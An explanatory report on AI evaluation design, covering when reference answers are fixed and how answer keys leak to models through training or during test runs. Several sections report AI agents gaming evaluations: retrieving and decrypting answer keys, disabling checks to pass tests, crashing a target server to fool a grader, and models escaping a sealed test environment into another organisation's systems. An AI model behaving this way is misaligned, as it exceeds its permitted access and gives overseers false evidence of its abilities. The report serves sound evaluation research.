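# When the correct answers in an AI evaluation are fixed: before the test, while it runs, or afterwards, and how each choice resists data leakage

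## What does it mean to fix an answer before, during or after a test?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what an AI system can do. Developers use evaluations to compare versions of a model, and regulators use them when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. Many evaluations are benchmarks, published test sets that different groups can run on different models to compare their scores.

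Most evaluations have the same parts. An item is a single question or task. The output is the model's response, such as a letter, an essay, a program or a changed file. The reference answer is the answer or solution that the test counts as correct, and the answer key is the stored set of reference answers. The scorer is the procedure that turns an output into a verdict, and the score summarizes the verdicts, often as a percentage. In a multiple-choice test, the scorer can be a line of code that checks whether two letters match.

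People can settle what counts as a correct answer before, during or after a test. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta for documenting evaluations in a standard form, describes three well-known benchmarks that illustrate the range. ImageNet, from 2009, measures whether a vision system can name the object in a photograph. People labelled the photographs beforehand, and the scorer compares the system's guess with the label. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 small programming problems. Its scorer runs the model's code against unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and check the output. MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 two-turn questions in areas such as writing and roleplay, where many different replies could be good. Another model, GPT-4, compares two models' replies and picks a winner.

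ImageNet uses pre-generated labels, which are reference answers stored before the evaluation starts. HumanEval is a functional test, which grades an output by running code during the evaluation. MT-Bench uses post-hoc judging, in which a person or model, called the judge, assesses an output that already exists.

### One shop, three versions of the test

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database, and an evaluator (the person or organisation running the test) wants to know whether a model can use the database to answer business questions.

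An evaluator can fix an answer before the test by storing it. For example, on 3 March an analyst counts the orders in a shop's database, gets 4,812, and saves that number with the question "How many orders are in the database?" On 10 September the evaluator gives the model a copy of the database, and a script checks whether the reply is 4,812. The copy must date from 3 March because the shop has taken more orders since then, and a model that correctly counted the orders in the live database would fail.

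The evaluator could instead store only the question. On 10 September the model gets the live database, and the evaluator's script counts the rows in the orders table at that moment. The count is now 6,350, and the script compares the model's reply with that number. Next week the same test will have a different right answer without the evaluator rewriting anything.

In the third version, the model writes a one-page sales summary for the shop's manager. The summary should include the order total, but it can get the total right and still be useless if, for example, it mentions a collapse in repeat business only after a list of best-selling mugs. A judge grades the summary two days later.

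The third version also measures something broader than counting, so choosing when to fix the answer is partly choosing which task to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the decision to automate scoring can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score, and away from the ability they care about. This best-practice document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

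### Five moments, and the condition for a leak

"Before", "during" and "after" are precise only when we specify the event they refer to. Five moments matter, and the shop example gives each one a date. The training cutoff is the date after which no new data entered the model's training, assumed here to be 30 June.

| Moment | Stored number | Query during the test | Judged summary |
|---|---|---|---|
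| Question written | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| Answer determined | 3 March | 10 September | 12 September |
| Training cutoff | 30 June | 30 June | 30 June |
| Model output | 10 September | 10 September | 10 September |
| Verdict | 10 September | 10 September | 12 September |

The second row needs the most care. An answer is determined once it follows from something that already exists, even if nobody has written it down. If the evaluator runs the counting query on 10 September on the frozen copy from March, it returns 4,812, as it would have on any day since 3 March. The answer was therefore determined six months before the query was run. The summary may have no reference answer, and its date in the table is the day the judge decides what is good enough.

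Those dates matter for contamination, also known as data leakage. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes it as information correlated with the answer reaching the system by a route other than the ability the score is meant to measure. What counts as contamination therefore depends on what the test is for. Recalling 4,812 from training is contamination if the shop's test is meant to measure database skills, but it would be the ability under test if the aim were to measure how well a model remembers published company figures.

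Put together with the five moments, this yields a general condition. A leak can happen only if the answer, or something equivalent to it, exists and is within the model's reach before the model's output is final. "Something equivalent" covers anything that gives the answer away without the intended work, such as a worked solution or a set of monthly totals that add up to 4,812. Write *t*<sub>A</sub> for the moment when the answer or its equivalent comes to exist, *t*<sub>C</sub> for the training cutoff and *t*<sub>O</sub> for the model's output. Then:

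- a leak through training requires *t*<sub>A</sub> < *t*<sub>C</sub>;
- a leak during the test itself requires *t*<sub>A</sub> < *t*<sub>O</sub>.

An answer can leak only if it already exists and the model can reach it. Existence alone is not enough, since an answer can sit for years in a place the model never reaches. The timing of the verdict is not part of either condition, so delaying the verdict does not prevent leakage unless the answer also comes into being later.

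The stored number meets both conditions. It existed for almost four months before the cutoff, so if the analyst put the test on a public website in March, a copy may be in the training data. It also existed on the day of the test, when a model with web access could have looked it up.

The live count of 6,350 did not exist on 30 June, so training data could not have contained it. A small risk of leakage remains during the run. If the evaluator's script counts first and writes the result to a log file in the model's working folder, the model can read it. An evaluator can remove that risk by taking a snapshot of the database when the model gets the question and running the count on it only after the model has replied. The model can also reach the database, which is itself "equivalent to the answer", but the test is meant to measure whether the model can get the answer from there.

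The judge can form an opinion of the summary only after it is written. The judge's list of criteria may exist earlier, however, and it can leak.

Evaluators can also limit who can see the answers instead of changing when they are fixed. ImageNet's organisers kept the labels for 100,000 test images on their own server, so the answers existed before the test but were not public. The International Network's document also recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce the risk of leakage.

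A model can also cheat without learning the answer, for example by finding the scoring script and editing it so that every reply passes. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination because the model has changed what the scorer does with an answer that was already fixed. Isolating the model from the answer and reading its transcripts help against contamination, while tampering calls for better protection of the scorer.

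### Annotators and evaluators

The usual ways of classifying evaluations leave out when the reference answer is fixed. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices that a designer faces: the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the scoring method. The paper does not present the list as complete. The closest entry is the scoring method, with "automated" and "human expert" as its example values. The International Network uses "automated" for any scoring without direct human judgement of the individual items, which includes both a script that looks up a stored letter and a language model that grades an essay.

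*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotators from evaluators by when they work. An annotator labels the test data before the system is evaluated, for example by marking the correct option in a multiple-choice item. An evaluator assesses the system's outputs, for example by rating the creativity of a poem it has written. A person or an AI system can fill either role. In the shop, the analyst who counted the orders in March was an annotator and whoever graded the sales summary in September was an evaluator, though the same employee could have done both.

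Carro and colleagues note that much of the literature uses "annotator" both for someone who writes the answer key and for someone who assesses a model's outputs. This makes it hard to tell whether the answers could have leaked. "Three experts annotated the data" may mean that the experts wrote an answer key that has been online since 2023, or that they read the model's replies last week. "Judge" is a safer word for someone who assesses outputs than "evaluator", which elsewhere usually means the organisation that runs the test.

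Under their framework, a test also needs a judge when its criteria have no mathematical definition and nobody has annotated the data beforehand. In the shop example, the stored number needs no judge because the analyst has already annotated the item. The live query needs none because "equal to the number of rows" is a mathematical criterion. The sales summary has neither an annotation nor a formula, so it needs a judge.

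The contrast between labelling first and checking later predates language-model judges. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) is about entity linking, the task of working out which person, place or thing a name in a text refers to. It contrasts the "pre-annotation evaluation regime", in which a system's links have to match labels made in advance, with a procedure in which people verify the links after the system produces them.

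### Where the timings get confused

The term "functional test" covers two designs with different weaknesses. One is the parameterised question, a template that the evaluator fills with new values each time. A program then computes the reference answer for those values. In the shop, the template might be "How many orders above €*x* came in between *date 1* and *date 2*?" The other design is the behaviour check, which tests what a submitted program does, or what state an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) left behind, without comparing the result with a stored answer. The evaluator might tell an agent to cancel every order that has gone unpaid for thirty days, then run code to confirm that those orders are cancelled and all others are untouched.

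Both scorers run during the test, but they differ in how vulnerable they are to leaks. Memorising last month's answers to the parameterised question doesn't help this month. The cancellation task stays the same between tests unless the evaluator changes it, so a script that solved it once will probably solve it again, and people can share that script.

A test can score answers as it runs and still use a standard that is years old. HumanEval's scorer runs the model's code on the day of the test, but the benchmark's programmers wrote the problems and unit tests in or before 2021. Bordes and colleagues list among its known limitations that the test cases are public, which enables contamination.

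Judging after a test can also rely on answers fixed beforehand, because judges often work from a rubric, a list of criteria usually written in advance. If the rubric for the sales summary includes "gives the total as 4,812 orders", it contains a stored reference answer. Rubrics are not always written all at once, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that evaluators may need to refine a rubric in the light of early outputs, and that they should document what they changed and why. Parts of a rubric refined this way were written before the first replies it was used on, and parts were written after.

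A question and its answer can be fixed at different times, so a new question does not guarantee a new answer. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) sorts attempts to limit contamination by which part of the test is dynamic. Some benchmarks collect or generate new items. Others, such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, reuse the same items but have a language model rate the replies instead of comparing them with stored solutions. In Chatbot Arena, users type in their own prompts and rate the replies, so both the items and the rating are dynamic. This sorting usefully separates different meanings of "dynamic", but it leaves out when the answer was fixed. If an evaluator rewords the shop question in September as "What is the order count in the March copy?", the answer still dates from March, and a model that has already learned the number 4,812 may well pass.

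### How common stored answers are

The best available count comes from *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 57 evaluation harnesses. A harness is the program that loads an evaluation's items, sends them to the model, applies the scorer and reports the results. The benchmark supplies the tasks and the standard of correctness, and one harness may run hundreds of benchmarks. The researchers took their sample from a curated list and from searches of the code-hosting site GitHub, requiring at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity in the previous year. They recorded which functions each harness supports, mainly from its documentation.

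They found that 52 of the 57 harnesses (91.2%) support what they call ground truth preparation, which means loading or computing reference material before scoring begins. This figure counts software packages that offer the function, so it doesn't show how many benchmarks use an answer key or how often anyone uses the function. The category also covers more than answer keys. It includes human annotations, search indexes, factual claims extracted from texts, statistical baselines and reference rankings.

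Fewer of the same harnesses support the alternatives, though many still do. 61.4% can set up a judge model, and 59.6% can score with model-based judgements. 40.4% can create test data on the fly, but that figure covers the inputs and doesn't show where the answers come from. Deterministic scoring is available in 89.5%, but that category includes both passing a unit test and matching a stored answer, so it gives little indication of when the answers are fixed.

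These shares overlap because one harness can do several things. Of the 57 harnesses, 52 can load reference material and 35 can set up a judge, so at least 30, more than half, can do both. With those, an evaluator who uses stored references could switch to a judge, or add one, without changing tools.

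## By what routes can answers reach the tested model?

Answers can reach a model through its training or while it is taking the test. Angulo and colleagues divide the training route into four types of contamination, according to what the leaked information is about: the test item itself (direct), the documents behind the item (derivative), the event that later settled its answer (temporal), or the pattern that many such items share (distributional). Their fifth type, acquired contamination, covers any answer that the model picks up during the test. Each type gets past the standard remedy for the one before it.

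### Four routes through training

Direct contamination occurs when a test item, usually with its answer, is in the training data. Someone publishes a benchmark, a web crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a model on the crawl. Evaluators can prevent this by holding the items out (keeping them private). Developers can also search their training data for test items and delete them, but the usual filters match shared strings of words and miss reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-4's level. They still class rewording as direct contamination, since holding the items out would have prevented it.

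Exposure does not always raise a score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found contamination levels from 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. Contamination generally went with significantly higher accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, but made little difference on MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge. The effect may also depend on the model's size. Angulo and colleagues cite a controlled study of machine translation in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. A leak that reaches every model can therefore change their ranking.

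Holding test items out does not prevent derivative contamination, in which the model has trained on the documents behind an item. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls, so a model can recall which gene a report linked to a disease. The shop's question would have the same weakness if the shop had announced its order total in a press release. Expert fields such as medicine and law are especially prone to this, because evaluators there usually need a public record to establish the right answer. They can track which sources are public and write questions that no single document answers, so that the model has to combine evidence.

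Tracking sources misses temporal contamination, in which the answer becomes public only after the item is written. Suppose evaluators give a model the genetic evidence available in 2022 and ask which gene causes a disease. Every source behind the question predates the gene's discovery, but a model trained on data from 2025 may answer from its training data instead of the evidence. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about matters that were still unresolved at the model's training cutoff, but they then have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, which outsiders cannot verify.

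Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, and take a drop as a sign that it remembered the older answers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that whether a drop appears depends heavily on how the evaluator constructs the questions. Scores on questions generated by a language model could follow a very different pattern over time from scores on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same materials. The presence or absence of a drop therefore doesn't settle whether the model was contaminated.

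In distributional contamination, a model has trained on so many items of one pattern that it can answer a new one, even a question about yesterday's events, without the reasoning that the test should measure. Angulo and colleagues point to models that score well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They propose choosing a set of such changes before scoring, all of which keep the tested ability the same, and reporting scores on the original and altered items side by side. A gap larger than chance is evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on the pattern.

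This type is the hardest to tell apart from legitimate learning. A model that has practised a million database queries may be good at them, in which case its score on the shop's test would be accurate. Angulo and colleagues set no universal threshold, because it depends on which ability the score is meant to measure.

### Answers found during the run

Even a test with new, private and unfamiliar questions can leak while it runs. Angulo and colleagues divide acquired contamination into three levels, according to the boundary the model crosses. At the lowest level, the answer is already inside the test environment, for example in a configuration file or in a code repository's history, where agents on the programming benchmark SWE-bench have found later fixes. At the middle level, the model finds the answer on the open web. At the highest level, it breaks out of the isolated test environment.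 In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and broke into another organisation's systems, and accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key there.

The remedies for training leaks don't help here. A model with web access can find the answers to a benchmark written that same day if someone has posted it online. The defences are to remove solutions from the environment, cut off the network and read the transcripts. At the highest level these may all fail, because the model has already escaped its isolation and could also have altered the transcript. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend collecting evidence from outside the run. An evaluator can monitor traffic at the edge of the network, or plant marked entries in the answer key that reveal a theft if they turn up later.

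### What a private test set leaves open

Angulo and colleagues' central claim, that a held-out test set closes only the direct route, follows from their definitions. Keeping the shop's question private does not remove the press release from the training data, stop the model from learning about later events, make the question's format less familiar, or prevent an agent from opening a results file that the evaluator left in its folder.

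A model cannot look up answers that are nowhere online, so holding items out gives some protection against acquired contamination for as long as they stay private. They may not stay private for long, because testing a closed model normally requires an evaluator to send the questions to the developer's servers. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces.

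### Which routes does each timing close?

An evaluator can block some routes that secrecy leaves open by choosing when to fix the answer. In the table below, "open" means that the timing alone gives no protection, "closed" means that it blocks the route, and "conditional" means that the result depends on a further choice by the evaluator. Functional tests have two columns because parameterised questions and behaviour checks leak differently.

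| Route | Before: stored answer | During: parameterised question with fresh values | During: behaviour check on a fixed task | After: judged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Open | Closed | Open | Conditional |
| Derivative | Open | Conditional | Open | Open |
| Temporal | Open | Closed | Open | Conditional |
| Distributional | Open | Conditional | Open | Open |
| Acquired | Open | Conditional | Open | Conditional |

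Checking behaviour on a fixed task resists leakage no better than checking against a stored answer, because a model can reuse a working solution. That solution can come from a published copy of the task, a tutorial the task's author used, a fix programmers released later, or a web search during the run.

Fresh values close the direct route if the template has enough possible values that draws rarely repeat. They also close the temporal route, because an answer that depends on values drawn during the run cannot have become public before the cutoff. The derivative cell is conditional because fresh values may be used to query old data. If the questions generated from the shop's template cover only the order total for a given month, a published list of monthly totals contains every answer. Live or randomly generated data would remove that problem.

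The distributional cell for fresh values is open to dispute. Angulo and colleagues list regenerating the items as one remedy for distributional contamination, and new numbers do stop a model from relying on old ones it has memorised. But a developer who can run the same generator can produce unlimited practice items, and the model may then learn the template itself. Fresh values close this route only if the evaluator also varies the structure of the question, or if the test is meant to measure skill at that template.

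Acquired contamination depends on where the evaluator keeps the program that computes the answer. A model that can read or run that program effectively has the answer, even if the evaluator has not run it yet.

In the last column, judging closes the direct route only if nobody has published the rubric or any highly rated replies to the same task. The derivative route stays open because a judge sees only the output. For example, if a model asked to review the research on a drug recalls a published review, the judge may just see a good review. The temporal route depends on what the judge is grading. A forecast cannot leak this way if its outcome arrives after the model's reply, but an essay about what will follow from the evidence available in 2022 can leak if the model already knows what followed. Judging leaves the distributional route open because a model can train on many examples of the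 kind of reply judges reward. The acquired route is conditional because the model might find the rubric during the run.

Some evaluators ask about past events and try to block the temporal route by limiting the model's web search to pages from before the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) concluded that search engines' date filters are not good enough for credible tests of this kind, and recommended stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

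### Measuring leaks during a web search

*Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2025), was the first paper to describe models finding benchmark answers online during a test. The researchers ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They searched the logs for links to copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions.

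HLE restricted access to its dataset on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some had also deleted the canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. In one log, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then replaced it with the one it had found.

On HLE, two of the agents did better on the questions with a retrieved copy, by over 10 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats this figure in *Background*, its page on cheating, without mentioning that it applies only to the affected questions. Across all of HLE, the drop is at most half a percentage point.

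The true effect may be larger, because the detector recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell. Some of the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, but others may have been legitimate sources.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They used 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, since revision sites, flashcard collections and forums often copy medical exam questions. Their main subject was Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web over many steps and leaves a full record of its searches, page visits and reasoning. They defined three levels of leakage and built a detector for each:

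- Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when the search results include a link that seems to lead to the benchmark or to exam questions. The detector compares each link with a list of patterns. The list is broad: it includes all of GitHub and words as common as "test" and "question".
- Question-context leakage occurs when the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage behind it, without the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
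- Explicit answer leakage occurs when a page gives the question together with its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and flags it only if it contains long verbatim parts of the question and pairs them with the right answer.

People checked the answer detector on two of the benchmarks. On MedQA, about 95% of the cases it flagged were real. On 160 questions from Medbullets, all the cases it flagged were real, but it found only 83% of the cases that people found, so the counts below may be somewhat low. The table compares questions with and without a leaked answer by combining the subgroups in Wang and colleagues' results.

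| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy with a leaked answer | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 75.8% |

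On every benchmark, the agent did better on questions with a leaked answer, but few questions outside MedMCQA had one. If it had done no better on the leaked questions than on the rest, its overall score would have been about 2.5 points lower on MedMCQA, 1.5 points lower on HLE-149 and less than half a point lower on the other four.

Wang and colleagues report a higher headline figure, inflation of up to 4%, on HLE-149, a carefully checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%). That gap is weak evidence of inflation. Only three of the questions had a leaked answer, which could add at most two points to the score. The rest would have to come from the two milder levels of leakage, which did not reliably help the agent. On MedQA and MedMCQA,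 the agent did better where no suspicious link appeared, so the same subtraction gives a negative number. With so few questions, the 4-point gap could also be due to chance.

### Were the leaked questions equally hard?

All these comparisons assume that questions with and without leaks are about equally hard, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the leaked questions could be easier for the model, because popular exam questions are the most likely to appear on revision sites and the model may already know them from training. They could also be harder, because an agent struggling with a hard question may search for longer and come across more exam pages.

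Han and colleagues' experiment shows that this is a practical problem. On GPQA, their agents did no better on the questions with a retrieved copy than on the others, which suggested that the leaks had no effect. But when the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, one agent's accuracy fell, an effect that the comparison between different questions had hidden. Wang and colleagues did not rerun their leaked questions with the leaking pages blocked, which would have been the most direct check.

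The researchers did track the agent's tentative answers to each question from step to step. When a page revealed the answer, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA, from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA and from 8% to 48% on MedXpertQA. These jumps overstate the effect, because the researchers counted a step with no tentative answer as wrong, and the agent might have solved some of the questions later without help. They also used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how soon an event happens, and found that once an answer had leaked, the agent's chance of reaching the correct answer at any given step was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high, depending on the benchmark. There is therefore much stronger evidence that leaked answers help on the affected questions than that they inflate the total score by any particular amount.

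Frequent leaks do not always inflate scores much. Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. Step Deep Research had a leakage rate of 9%.

The third agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, perhaps because its search favours curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But when the researchers gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, they found leaks in 65 of them (the paper's main text puts the rate at 78%). Limiting an agent to reputable sources does not prevent leaks when the benchmark came from the same sources.

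### The BrowseComp correction

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test how well a model can find information on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes how Anthropic's model recognised the test, found its protected answer key and used it.

Anthropic corrected its results on 6 March 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detector had flagged 11 problems that a team of cooperating agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

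The size of a correction depends partly on how the evaluator makes it. For its best result with a single agent, Anthropic marked the flagged problems as wrong instead of running them again. If it had done that with the team's 11 problems, the score would have fallen by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Marking problems wrong penalises a model for those it could have solved honestly, while a second run gives it another chance. A less capable model may also lose more in a second run. Anthropic also flagged 11 problems for its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose agents solved only five of them again, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both corrections cover only the cases that the improved detector caught.

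### Why a leak belongs to a single run

Both runs used the same BrowseComp questions and answers, but the agents could use different pages. Angulo and colleagues conclude that acquired contamination is a property of one model, in one harness, at one time. A benchmark's authors can say when they wrote the questions, which sources they used and whether they published the answers. But they cannot know whether someone running the test next year will allow web access or leave a solution in the working folder, or whether that person's model will find it.

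Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's agents regularly retrieved copies of benchmarks from Hugging Face, while agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using their own search tools, almost never retrieved a link to the site. The researchers suspected that those tools could not read Hugging Face's dataset previews. If so, a software update could give these agents access to the copies without any change to the benchmark or the model.

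The people who run the test therefore have to check for acquired contamination themselves, and Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form reports the result with the score rather than with the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because the test would then depend on the model obeying. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE with web access, it blocked a list of sites, had another model review every transcript for signs of a retrieved answer, and had people check the flagged cases. It marked confirmed cases as wrong.

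Reading transcripts can also reveal a model that manipulates the scorer without learning any answer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe searching past test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, for agents that found answers and agents that manipulated the scorer. They call the first problem solution contamination and the second grader gaming. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, some agents looked up newer versions of the code, and this led to a success in at least 0.1% of the logs. Others disabled checks to pass the tests, in at least 0.2%. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, agents gamed the grader by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scorer counted this as a success in at least 4.8% of the logs.

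As NIST explains, a score's validity depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent. The score can be invalid even if the model did not know that it was breaking a rule. An agent that finds the answer in its working folder may have followed every instruction in the prompt, but its success is still weak evidence of the ability that the evaluator wanted to measure.

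## How long does an answer key written in advance stay useful?

Writing an answer key before the test does not protect against any of the leak routes, but stored keys have other advantages. Once people have written the key, scoring costs almost nothing. Two laboratories that score the same outputs against the same key get the same result, so they can compare a new model with one tested years earlier. If the key is public, anyone who spots a wrong answer can report it.

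### Errors in the key

Until someone reports and corrects an error in the key, every model that answers the question correctly loses a point. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint on such errors in MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions, then picked out the 69 on which all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one.

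An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found the key wrong in 34 of these cases. Yue and Vance found 29 more errors among the other 35 and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

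When all 12 models agreed against the key, the key was usually wrong (63 of 69 questions). That is not MMLU's overall error rate, because the 69 questions are not a random sample. Adding the 29 newly found errors to the 85 that MMLU-Redux had corrected gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. The true number could be much higher, because checking for unanimous disagreement missed 51 of the 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had found. It also cannot reveal an error that some of the models have learned from the key itself.

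The 61 questions lowered each of the 12 models' scores by about 1.1 points. All 12 lost the same points, so their ranking is unaffected. Errors on questions where models disagree can change a ranking. Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, are flawed, with problems that include ambiguous wording, wrong keys and grading issues. After researchers revised the benchmark, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second.

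Errors also spread when a new benchmark borrows items from an old one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty items in JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' replies, back to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. JudgeBench uses the existing keys to decide which of GPT-4o's replies are correct, so when an MMLU-Pro key was wrong, a judge that assessed the replies correctly was marked wrong.

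MMLU-Pro introduced an error into a virology question from MMLU. The correct answer in the original key was that the cell dies by apoptosis, a form of programmed death. MMLU-Pro expanded the question from four options to ten, and a language model added the option that the cell bursts through rapid replication, which is also defensible but counts as wrong.

### Measuring inflation with a matched test

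A correct key loses value if models have learned it. Researchers can estimate how much this inflates scores by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and giving both to the same models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a new test of 1,205 problems called GSM1k.

People wrote the problems without help from language models, aiming for the same number of solution steps as in GSM8K. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. That check and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed 170 more so that the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K, since models tend to do worse with larger numbers.

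The researchers also checked whether the two tests were equally hard:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two older language models that had not trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both.

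Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. A small gap for a single model is weak evidence, because the tests have only about 1,200 and 1,300 problems, and a model that gets 80% right could show a 3-point difference by chance. Repeated gaps within a family are stronger evidence.

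A model with inflated scores may still be able to reason. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

A model with no gap between its scores on the old and new tests may still have seen, or even memorised, the old one. If it can solve any problem of this kind, it will do equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues thought this was the likelier explanation for the strongest models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubted that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data of that model alone.

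A gap does not prove contamination either. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new test may be harder in some way nobody matched, or that a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its problems. Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's text. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this training had passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models showed almost no gap even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

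MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, an existing coding benchmark, and updates the tests to match. In a more recent comparison than GSM1k, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran both versions on two current models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but a changed requirement can also make a task harder, so we can't attribute them entirely to familiarity with the originals.

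### Can anyone show that a model has not seen the key?

A matched test is expensive, so researchers also look for direct traces of the key. Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with the test, but this search misses reworded items and can flag items that did not leak from the test. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which describes a speech model, reports exact matches in the model's training data for 20% of the prompts in one test and 36% in another. According to the paper, most were short factual questions, such as what the capital of New Zealand is, which appear independently in many collections. Removing the matching prompts lowered most systems' scores, probably because those questions were easy.

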